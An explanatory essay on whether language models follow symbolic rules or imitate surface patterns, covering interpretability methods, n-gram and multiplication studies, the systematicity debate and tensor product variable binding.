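# Between symbolic rules and pattern imitation: how to describe the internal organisation of language models

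## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an artificial neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. A training procedure adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model's predictions are good. Nobody writes down the steps the model uses to compute those probabilities, so researchers have to find out what the trained network does. Results from experiments on the models' internals don't fit well with either of two common descriptions, that the models follow rules over symbols, roughly as a computer program does, or that they imitate patterns on the surface of their training text. The dispute is about the models' internal organisation, meaning the states inside a trained model that affect its output, and how those states affect one another.

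Suppose a model receives the text "dax wug dax, blick tiv blick, fep zorp" and continues it with "fep". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Llama3-70B, an openly available model, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used random items from the model's own vocabulary instead of nonsense words, and no item appeared in more than one example of the same problem. Some problems followed the ABA pattern shown above, and others followed ABB ("dax wug wug"). After two complete examples, the model finished the third correctly 95% of the time. Marcus and colleagues had used similar patterns in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. The patterns are useful in both studies because, with arbitrary items, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

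Several different mechanisms inside the model could all produce "fep". The model might contain a rule, "the third item equals the first", and apply it. It might retain traces of many passages in which a word repeats after one other word ("day after day", "step by step") and complete the new text to resemble them. Or it might copy whatever stands two places back, because copying from there fitted the earlier examples, without any internal state that represents "the first item".

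### Classical symbol systems

The rule-following description is modelled on the digital computer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn traced classical models of the mind to the machines of Turing and von Neumann. These models kept the idea that the computing relevant to thought consists of operations on structured symbols. A classical symbol system has discrete tokens, so a stored item is "fep" or "zorp" and never something in between. It also has variables, which are places that can hold any item. Its rules respond only to the form and arrangement of the symbols, and the same rule works on any content.

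A program of this sort would set X to "fep" and Y to "zorp", take the pattern X Y X from the earlier examples, and print the value of X. The procedure would be the same if "Tuesday" replaced "fep". The program would also be no more likely to make an error on a rare word than on a common one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives two conditions for a system with linguistic structure: a combinatorial syntax, which builds complex expressions out of simpler ones, and a compositional semantics, on which the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. In such a system, certain abilities come together, which philosophers call systematicity. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry".

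Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted all this with neural networks, in which simple units sum their inputs and the weights on the connections are the only lasting memory. But they accepted that a network can implement a classical system, since an ordinary computer can be built from such units. The fact that a language model is a network multiplying matrices therefore leaves open whether it handles symbols by rules at some level of description.

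### Surface statistics

Surface statistics are regularities in which words occur near which others, without reference to what produced them. The simplest machine that uses nothing else is the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n−1 words before it by counting. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, work through the case n = 2, the bigram model, on a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, and "am" follows it twice, so

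$P(\text{am} \mid \text{I}) = C(\text{I am}) / C(\text{I}) = 2/3$,

where C stands for a count. The remaining third goes to "do". After "am", the word "Sam" gets one half and the end of the sentence gets the other half. After "green", "eggs" is certain and "ham" has probability zero, though a reader of English would accept "green ham" without trouble.

Adding more text only partly helps in estimating word probabilities from counts, because many word sequences still never occur. In a collection of 9,332 restaurant queries, "i" occurs 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, which gives a usable probability of 0.33. But most pairs of the eight words in Jurafsky and Martin's table never occur in the collection, even though they chose words that go together. The problem is worse for longer contexts. Jurafsky and Martin doubt that even the whole web would give good estimates for what follows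 "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", because people keep producing new sentences.

Bigram counts capture some grammar, such as the fact that a verb usually follows "to". But the table has no count for "fep zorp", because the pair occurs in no corpus and "zorp" has not occurred earlier in the prompt. Llama3-70B is therefore not handling such problems by looking up adjacent words in a table.

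A language model also doesn't search a store of ready-made answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that does in 1981. Now known as Blockhead, it converses by retrieving replies that its builders prepared for every possible exchange. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part I*, treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis to be refuted with evidence. They grant that language models can reproduce long stretches of training text word for word, but argue that the models also blend patterns into new text. A serious version of the imitation view therefore has to allow for looser and longer patterns than an n-gram table holds, and for similarity between words that never occurred together.

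### From input text to next token

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". It then turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, and combines this with information about the token's position. The resulting vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds to it.

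A layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP neurons. Attention heads copy information from some text positions to another. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from each position it can draw on. The inner product of query and key measures how relevant a position is. The head converts these scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to mix the values, then transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head might carry information from "class" to "it". MLP neurons work within a single position. Each one responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own vector in proportion to the response.

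After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

If there are only three candidate tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

If we assume for simplicity that each nonsense word is one token, the residual stream at the position of "zorp" begins with a vector for "zorp" and no information about "fep". Some attention head has to fetch "fep" from earlier in the text. The dispute is about what determines whether the model fetches the first item, as ABA requires, or repeats the second, as ABB would require.

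Researchers describe the proposed internal organisation of language models in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes, such as "the subject of this sentence is plural". Models usually encode a feature as a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that the network computes on a given input) rather than in a single neuron, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that together account for its behaviour on a task. If the network is drawn as a graph, with attention heads and neurons as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a part of that graph. Circuits can have many components. The one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, for working out who receives something in a sentence, has 26 attention heads in seven functional classes, according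 to Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*.

### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers mainly use three tools to test whether a model encodes a feature or whether a circuit does what its discoverers claim. These tools support conclusions of different strength.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To probe for grammatical number, the researcher collects sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, records the activations at some layer, and looks for a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about number, but the model may not use it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could recover the word from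 the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they disable a component or erase some information and measure what gets worse. A competent model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that verb agreement suffered, which is evidence that the model used that information.

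If a neuron helps encode many features, ablating it disturbs all of them, so a drop in accuracy does not show what the neuron contributed. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a more careful method in 2020. The researcher trains a probe, removes from the activations the information it uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this to remove the information that linear probes can detect. The model then makes its prediction from the edited activations.

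Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal states with the corresponding state from another input. Millière and Buckner explain it with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and it produces "Berlin". The researcher then runs the German prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the saved French one. A convenient way to measure the effect is to subtract the score for "Berlin" from the score for "Paris" before and after the patch. If the difference rises sharply, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the rest of the network uses it.

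The choice of prompts matters a good deal because a patch transfers every difference between the two states. Yang and colleagues applied both patching and ablation to the ABA and ABB problems. They built pairs of prompts in which the same token ended an example but played a different role, so a patch could not succeed just by transferring the token. Patching tests whether changing a state changes the answer in the predicted way, while ablation tests whether the model needs the component. Neither test alone is enough to determine the right name for what the component does. Researchers working on causal abstraction study when a match between interventions and a proposed algorithm justifies that name.

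### Objective, output and organisation

People arguing about language models often confuse what training rewards, what the model outputs, and how the model is organised internally. The main phase of training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the token that actually came next; later phases reward other things, such as answers that people rank highly. Kelly points out that "pattern matching" is a fair name for the pressure of next-token training but describes almost nothing about the system this pressure produces. Similarly, describing a river as gravity acting on water is true but leaves the shape of the drainage system unexplained. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the corresponding mistake of inferring, from the fact that training minimises prediction error, that the model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason.

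The training objective still affects behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted letters more accurately when the right answer was a number that is common in text. But models with the same objective and equally good output can use different mechanisms. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on ABA and ABB problems under different conditions. In one comparison, all the models were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of input, yet an intervention meant to swap the rule changed the answer in 98% of cases at one extreme and in almost none at the other.

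The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a vocabulary for such distinctions in 1982. His computational level concerns the problem that a system solves, his algorithmic level the representations and procedures by which it solves the problem, and his implementation level their physical realisation. Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level. Outputs are not one of Marr's levels; they are evidence that an account at any level has to fit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, a paper of 2024, adds a useful caution: one can apply the levels to the learning process, in which case "the algorithm" is the training method, or *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) can be read

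 for the alternative, which is to apply them to the trained model's own representations and procedures. The second use is the relevant one for questions about internal organisation.

Researchers disagree about where the algorithmic level ends and the implementation level begins. Millière and Buckner hold that research on circuits aims at the algorithmic level, whereas Ku and colleagues list circuits and activation patching under implementation. Kelly reserves implementation for the transformer architecture and the hardware it runs on. So two researchers can agree on every patching result and still disagree about whether anyone has found the model's algorithm.

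There are five competing accounts of how language models are organised internally. The first is that models imitate surface patterns, so they answer by resemblance to their training text and fail on inputs that don't resemble it. The second is that models have learned to process symbols, using working equivalents of variables and rules that formed inside the network during training. The third is that a model is a collection of heuristics, local rules that each favour certain answers when the input fits a limited pattern, and that these combine to produce good performance. The fourth is that the computation is continuous, running over vectors that vary by degrees, so any description of it in rules is an approximation. The fifth is that several kinds of mechanism coexist in one model, and the task and the input determine which of them governs the output.

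## The view that models imitate surface patterns

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known statement of the imitation view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together stretches of text from its training data according to how likely the pieces are to combine, without reference to their meaning. They called this system a stochastic parrot because it chooses words partly by chance and, like a parrot, repeats forms without understanding them. They had GPT-3 and its predecessors in mind.

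Bender and colleagues argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, but training text contains only the forms. When people talk, they have something to convey, and they keep track of what they and their listeners both know. Training on text includes none of this, so Bender and colleagues concluded that language models produce text without communicative intent or a model of the world. They granted that transformers, unlike n-gram models, can write several paragraphs that seem coherent, but they attributed the coherence to the reader, who imagines an author behind any fluent text. They also cited tests of language understanding on which models did well only because the test items contained accidental cues.

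The view that models imitate surface patterns combines a claim about meaning with a claim about mechanism. The argument that models learn only from form supports the claim about meaning better. The rules of a classical symbol system also operate only on form, so a model that learned from form alone could still have become a system with variables and rules. Whether it joins sequences together instead is an empirical question about its internal organisation.

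### A machine that answers from a table

Good output can't show whether a model does more than imitate surface patterns. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine, known as Blockhead, that produces good output by retrieving prepared replies. The number of different strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types within the hour, but Block concludes that it has the intelligence of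 a toaster, because its programmers came up with all its replies, including any clever puns.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He thought that some kinds of processing rule intelligence out, not that the processing must be human-like. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agreed that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argued that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process. He compared the machine to a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else whispers to him. They disagree about the concept of intelligence, but whoever is right, looking up an answer and working it out can produce the same transcript.

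An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposed that there are about $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, which gives

$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$

strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his argument needs the machine to be logically possible, not feasible. That is fair for a thesis about the concept of intelligence. But anyone who makes a claim about real language models has to care about feasibility, and Llama3-70B has about $7 \times 10^{10}$ weights. A real model has to manage with vastly less than a table of conversations, so a defender of the imitation view owes an account of how the model gets from text it has seen to text it hasn't.

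### How far n-gram rules go

One possibility is that the model falls back on shorter or looser matches. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how well this describes a transformer with 160 million parameters, trained on a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, called TinyStories. His rules take up to seven tokens of context and keep each token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words in training. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word, and then "dog". With seven tokens, there are 378 distinct rules.

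Nguyen took 100 stories that the model had not been trained on, about 22,000 tokens, and for each token found the rule whose predicted probabilities came closest to the model's. He then checked whether the rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same next token.

| Rules available, with up to seven tokens of context | Same top token as the model |
|---|---|
| One fixed procedure: use the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training data | 56.7% |
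| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.6% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.1% |
| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 78.0% |

A larger model trained on Wikipedia made predictions that matched those of its best n-gram rule 68% of the time. The rules also reproduce some of the small model's mistakes. In a story containing "Roxy loved to climb", both the model and its closest rule predicted "play" instead of "climb", because "play" tended to follow "loved to" in other stories. Nguyen also trained the model five times on the same data in different orders. Predictions that varied little between runs tended to be close to those of some n-gram rule, even when the context was rare.

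This is good evidence that simple statistics strongly influence what a small model writes. It's weaker evidence about how the model works, because Nguyen chose the rule separately for each prediction, after seeing it. With 378 rules to choose from, one will often match even if no single rule predicts well. Nguyen acknowledges that his rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, since nothing in his account determines in advance which rule will apply. The fairest measure of how well a table-based mechanism matches the model is therefore the 56.7% agreement achieved by the one fixed procedure, and many of those matches must come from easy tokens that almost any predictor would get right. Nguyen also thinks the best models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules, for instance when they write a rhyming poem on a topic the user chooses.

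### Multiplication and fragments of computations

Arithmetic is a sharper test because the right procedure is known. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents each multiplication as a graph whose nodes are the intermediate results. To work out 7 × 49 by hand, a person computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes down 3 and carries 6, computes 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and reads off 343. Larger numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

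In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. To test whether the models just lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which covered nearly every problem up to a certain size. The range included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit problems, but not four-digit by three-digit ones. The model was almost perfect on new problems within the range, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written-out intermediate steps. They also kept training long after accuracy within the range had levelled off, in case a general method emerged late, but none did. This extended training cost 50,000 dollars for the version without written steps.

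Wrong answers were often right in part, and there was a pattern to the parts. Dziri and colleagues predicted it with a measure of how much some part X of the input reduces the uncertainty H about a digit Y of the output:

$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \dfrac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For example, a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 9 always ends in 3. Knowing those two digits leaves no uncertainty, so H(Y | X) is zero and the measure takes its maximum value of 1. The first digit of the product also correlates strongly with the first digits of the factors. The models learned both shortcuts, so they could get the first and last digits of a product right without doing the full multiplication.

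Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers solve such problems largely by matching fragments of computations seen in training, and that this exposure partly explains their success on new problems. GPT-3's failure on larger numbers shows that it had not learned long multiplication as a general procedure. But a fragment such as "add the carried 6 to 28" is a step of a procedure, and a model that reuses such steps in new combinations is doing more than tracking which digits tend to be adjacent. The result is therefore evidence for a richer kind of pattern matching than the n-gram rules describe.

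### When the right answer is an improbable text

McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for traces of next-word prediction in tasks where word frequencies should not matter. One task used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". A program that decodes rot-13 is equally accurate whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble, but the language models were less accurate when the correct answer was an improbable string of words. The letter-counting result for GPT-4 described earlier showed the same pattern.

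The models may still have some internal process that decodes the message imperfectly. Suppose this process favours the correct string over an alternative by 4 to 1. If the alternative is ten times as probable in English, the combined odds for the correct string are 4 to 10, and the model writes the wrong answer. If the correct string is ten times as probable, the odds are 40 to 1 in its favour. The same decoding process then looks reliable on common sentences and poor on rare ones. McCoy and colleagues themselves remarked that it's striking that a system trained to predict the next word can do rot-13 at all.

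The studies of multiplication and ciphers tested systems from 2023 or earlier, so they are out of date as evidence of what models can do. Later reports on related weaknesses are mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite two papers, from 2024 and 2025, in which GPT-4o and models of similar quality failed on simple variants of a logic puzzle about working out Cheryl's birthday from what two people say they know. But Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, retried a prompt that critics had used in 2025 to show that models don't grasp grammar. The prompt introduces "glart" as both a noun for a group of aliens and a verb for pleasing, and asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had wanted and added a sensible caveat about the verb. Futrell and Mahowald don't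 recommend judging models by single prompts, and neither their trial nor the birthday puzzle repeats the tests on multiplication and ciphers, so these reports don't show whether newer models' performance still depends on the size of the numbers or the probability of the answer.

### A precise version of pattern matching

The term "pattern matching" explains little without a rule for which new inputs match. Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed treating two fragments of input as interchangeable when they have produced the same results in the contexts they share. A pattern matcher in this sense can handle a new input if swapping interchangeable fragments turns it into one from training. The set of all such inputs is the coverage of the training data.

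Take a task with two steps: add the first two numbers, then multiply by the third. The training data contain

- (2, 5, 3) → 21
- (3, 4, 3) → 21
- (2, 5, 6) → 42
- (1, 6, 8) → 56

The learner isn't told the rule. In training, the fragments "2, 5" and "3, 4" have both appeared before a 3, with the same result. If the learner treats them as interchangeable, it can answer the new problem (3, 4, 6) by replacing "3, 4" with "2, 5" and giving the training answer for (2, 5, 6), which is 42.

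The problem (1, 6, 6) is not covered. Its answer is also 42, but "1, 6" has appeared only before an 8, and no other fragment has appeared there, so the learner has no evidence that "1, 6" behaves like "2, 5". The problem (3, 4, 9) is not covered either, because no fragment in the training data has come before a 9. A system that added and multiplied would get both right. Agreement in a single context can also mislead. If the third number is 0, every pair gives the same result, so a learner that relied on that context alone would treat all pairs as interchangeable.

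This definition makes the imitation view testable. Reliable success outside the coverage would show that the model does more than match patterns, while correct answers inside it are compatible with both pattern matching and a general procedure. The collapse that Dziri and colleagues found on larger multiplications is roughly what we would expect from a pattern matcher, since long numbers require combinations of steps that have no counterpart in training.

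Small transformers seem to form groups of interchangeable items. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained some on an artificial language in which a word of class M always comes before a word of class N, and a P word before a Q word. Each class had fifty words, and the training data left out some of the possible pairs. The models learned to predict an N word after an M word, but bigram counts would give the same prediction, since each M word had appeared before many N words. The researchers therefore also gave the models artificial embeddings that lay between the average M embedding and the average P embedding. These vectors don't correspond to any word, so they have no bigram counts. Early in training, the models predicted N words after vectors near the M average and Q words after vectors near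 the P average, with a smooth change in between. In the largest model this structure broke down after very long training, when the model had come to rely on memorising particular pairs.

A defender of the imitation view can accept all this, but must then concede that a learner with internal states for groups of interchangeable fragments has gone beyond surface statistics. To swap "3, 4" for "2, 5", a network needs some internal state that is alike for both, and in the example that state stands for a sum of seven, whether or not anyone calls it that.

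### Only surface statistics, or output that depends on them?

The view that models imitate surface patterns can be a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that a model tracks only surface statistics, meaning which words go with which. The weak claim is that a model's output depends heavily on how often similar text appeared in its training data, whatever else happens inside the model.

People often defend the strong claim with an argument from principle, which Futrell and Mahowald call the String Statistics Strawman. The argument is that language has a structure that statistics over word strings can't capture, so language models can't capture it either, because they are statistical systems trained on word strings. Futrell and Mahowald reply that training on strings doesn't limit a system to representing strings. Children learn to speak from sound, and nobody concludes that they represent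 only sounds. A system can also be both probabilistic and structured. For example, a grammar can build sentences out of nested phrases and assign a probability to each way of building them.

What a network learns depends on more than the strings it is trained on. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study in which networks learned to turn statements into questions by a rule about linear order. Such a rule, for example "move the first auxiliary verb to the front", works for "the dog can bark" but turns "the dog that can bark is asleep" into nonsense. In a 2025 study, models trained on the same data with a different objective learned the rule that follows sentence structure. So the argument from principle fails, and the strong claim needs evidence about particular models.

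Goldstein and Levinstein raise four objections to the stochastic-parrot view. They ask whether models represent the world, but all four objections also bear on the strong claim. One is that the argument would also deny understanding to people, because human thinking involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning too, and nobody denies that people understand things. A defender can answer that people learn language by sharing thoughts with others, which Bender and colleagues said training on text never includes. The comparison with people then shows only that statistical learning doesn't rule out understanding.

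They also argue that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. A model would continue a physics textbook better with some grasp of physics. This is right, but shortcuts also reduce prediction error, and GPT-3 did find the shortcut for last digits. We can't tell from the training objective whether a model builds a representation or uses a shortcut.

Another objection to this view is that models have abilities nobody trained for directly, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, or doing better when told to reason step by step. The best reply is that web text is full of lists of examples and worked solutions, so next-token training may have rewarded these abilities. GPT-3 also still failed at larger multiplications when it reasoned step by step. But the reply about web text does little to explain the ABA problems, which Llama3-70B usually solved even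 with random tokens. The model may well have learned from many texts that such patterns continue, but this regularity is about repetition and holds for any token, so counts of which words go together can't capture it.

The last of the four objections is based on what researchers have found inside models. In studies of board games and maps, for example, a model's activations carried information about positions that were never explicit in the text. A defender of the surface-pattern view can reply that a probe may detect information the model doesn't use. That worry was reasonable when probes were the only evidence, but it is weaker where researchers have changed an internal state and the output has changed to match. Such experiments are the right kind of evidence because the dispute is about what happens inside the model, and the other three objections rely on evidence from outside it.

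Goldstein and Levinstein treat memorisation as a separate challenge. They respond to it by citing a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones, then much later switched to a general method and did well on both. But this was a tiny model with a single task, and Dziri and colleagues looked for the same late switch in GPT-3's multiplication and didn't find it. The example therefore refutes the claim that such networks can only memorise, but it doesn't show that a given language model has stopped memorising on a given task. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that models sometimes fail, as in the "reversal curse", where a model that handles "A is B" fails on "B is A".

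The ABA results and the interventions on internal states refute the strong claim but not the weak one. Defenders of the weak claim can explain the cipher results, the reversal curse and the good fit of n-gram rules to small models without denying that models have internal structure. The weak claim also challenges the view that models apply rules without regard to content, because a program that did so would make no more errors on rare words than on common ones.

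## The view that models have learned to process symbols

The reason to look for variables and rules inside a trained network goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against neural networks as models of the mind. They were writing about much smaller networks, but their argument is still a clear statement of what a network would have to contain to count as processing symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone could memorise the entry for "John loves the girl" and skip the entry for "the girl loves John". Native speakers never have gaps like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought is systematic in the same way. They preferred to argue from systematicity rather than from the more familiar claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, because a critic can reply that no actual person does.

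Their explanation was that the thoughts behind the two sentences consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can build one can build the other. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out, they limited this to pairs of sentences in which the shared words have the same meaning.

The systematicity challenge is to explain a pattern of behaviour, not just reproduce it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences, written in logical notation as aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list, which is probably the most efficient method for such a small language. But if every mind that speaks the language has exactly these four sentences, the list doesn't explain why none has only three. A system that combines a, b and R has all four by default, and would have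 a gap only if a rule were added, such as one that allows only a to come first.

Suppose a network makes inferences using one node that stands for "A and B", another that stands for "A", and a connection that lets the first activate the second. The network makes the right inference, but the first node doesn't contain the second, and the network needs another connection to get from "C and D" to "C". A classical machine has a single operation that applies to any expression of the form "P and Q" and writes down P. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore asked for representations that have other representations as parts, and processes that respond to that structure. They did not ask for written rules, because a classical machine can have its whole program wired in, as long as the symbols it works on are explicit. So for language models, it matters whether researchers find anything that works like a symbol,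 but not whether they find a stored rule.

### The dilemma and the replies

The argument leaves the defender of neural networks with a dilemma. A network can't explain systematicity unless it has structured representations and processes that respond to them, but if it has these, it implements a symbol system rather than offering an alternative to one. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that one could also read the two halves as a single objection, that networks can't explain how thoughts are built out of parts.

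One reply denies that there is much to explain. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) reports the philosopher Kent Johnson's view that the intuitive definitions of systematicity in language are false, because classes of expression overlap instead of dividing neatly. For example, "give" and "donate" both fit in "they ___ a book to the library", but only "give" fits comfortably in "they ___ the library a book". This makes it hard to say exactly which abilities come together. But the objection hardly affects the pair "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", which is enough to raise the question of systematicity.

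Other critics have tried to build systematic networks. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met the challenge with a transformer trained on many small artificial languages. In each language, some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them, such as "repeat three times". The network saw a few examples and had to interpret a new combination. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They generated 100 new test strings for the same grammar and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the strings and always wrong on 25.

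The errors depended on things that shouldn't matter to a symbol system. On one string, with the examples in a fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when it had to generalise to green and 16% of the time when it had to generalise to yellow. It could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, the range in its training, but not once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas left rules that produced four discs out of a new network's training, the network couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although it had seen shorter and longer outputs. They also argue that perfect scores wouldn't have met the challenge, since Lake and Baroni don't explain why their network should be systematic. That seems right, and it is a reason to look at mechanisms. These failures occurred in a specialised network, and we can't assume that a large language model shares them.

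Another reply is that networks can have structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn listed this among their opponents' options but dismissed it as utopian because there were no serious proposals for it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that there had been many attempts, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Tensor products, described below, are the best known of these attempts.

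That reply leads to the other half of the dilemma, the charge of mere implementation. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that "implementation" is ambiguous. It can mean running an algorithm on a computational architecture, such as a processor with a memory, or building that architecture out of some physical material. Engineers can make logic gates from vacuum tubes or integrated circuits, and a program runs on either. But if nothing in a device works as a logic gate, the device doesn't have that architecture and the program can't run on it. So we can't assume that a network implements a symbol system without checking whether it has the right architecture.

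Piccinini concluded that brains lack the digital architecture that classical symbols need, though some of their representations may still be language-like. Two anonymous readers objected that one architecture can implement another, so graded neural activity might, at a higher level, behave like a machine with discrete symbols. He replied that such a virtual machine requires stored instructions and memory addresses, which are the architecture in dispute. This is a good answer if "virtual machine" means software running on a computer. But one of the readers had required only that the states of large groups of neurons map onto the states of a symbol system, and a system could meet that condition without storing a program.

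The objection that a network merely implements a symbol system matters to people who want networks to replace symbols in a theory of the human mind. It isn't really an objection to an account of how a language model works. Finding that Llama3-70B implements a symbol system would be a substantial discovery, because we know the transformer architecture completely and nothing in it is a variable in the classical sense. Any variables would have to come from the weights learned in training.

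### How a vector can hold a structure

It isn't obvious that a list of numbers can represent who loves whom. Suppose the vector for John is (1, 2) and the vector for the girl is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) in either order, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" get the same vector.

Smolensky (1987) described a solution the year before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper and set it out at length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). Each role in the structure has a vector, as does each filler. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products called a tensor product. It then adds the grids to represent the whole structure.

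Let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved be (0.8, −0.6). Binding John to the first role and the girl to the second gives

$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -1.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$.

The sum on the right represents "John loves the girl". Neither John's numbers nor the girl's are visible in it. To find out who the lover is, multiply each row by the lover vector and add up:

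$3 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0.8 = 1$ and $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$.

The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same operation with the loved vector gives (3, 1), the vector for the girl. The grid for "the girl loves John" has rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), so the two sentences now have different representations, although both are built from the same vectors.

The recovery is exact because the role vectors are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles. If the loved vector were (1, 0) instead, the two roles would overlap, and reading out the lover in the same way would return (2.8, 2.6), which is John plus 60% of the girl. A different readout vector, (0, 1.25), would still recover John exactly. Such a vector exists as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Penn, in *Tensor Product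 “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, lists orthonormality and linear independence as the two conditions for getting the original items back. Vectors with two entries allow only two independent roles, so a third would make interference unavoidable. Smolensky presented this graceful saturation, in which confusion sets in gradually as structures grow, as an advantage.

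A filler can also be a structure. To represent "Mary thinks that John loves the girl", the network can bind the whole grid above to the role of "what Mary thinks". But each level of nesting multiplies the size of the representation. The grid has four numbers, binding it to another two-entry role produces eight numbers, and the next level produces sixteen.

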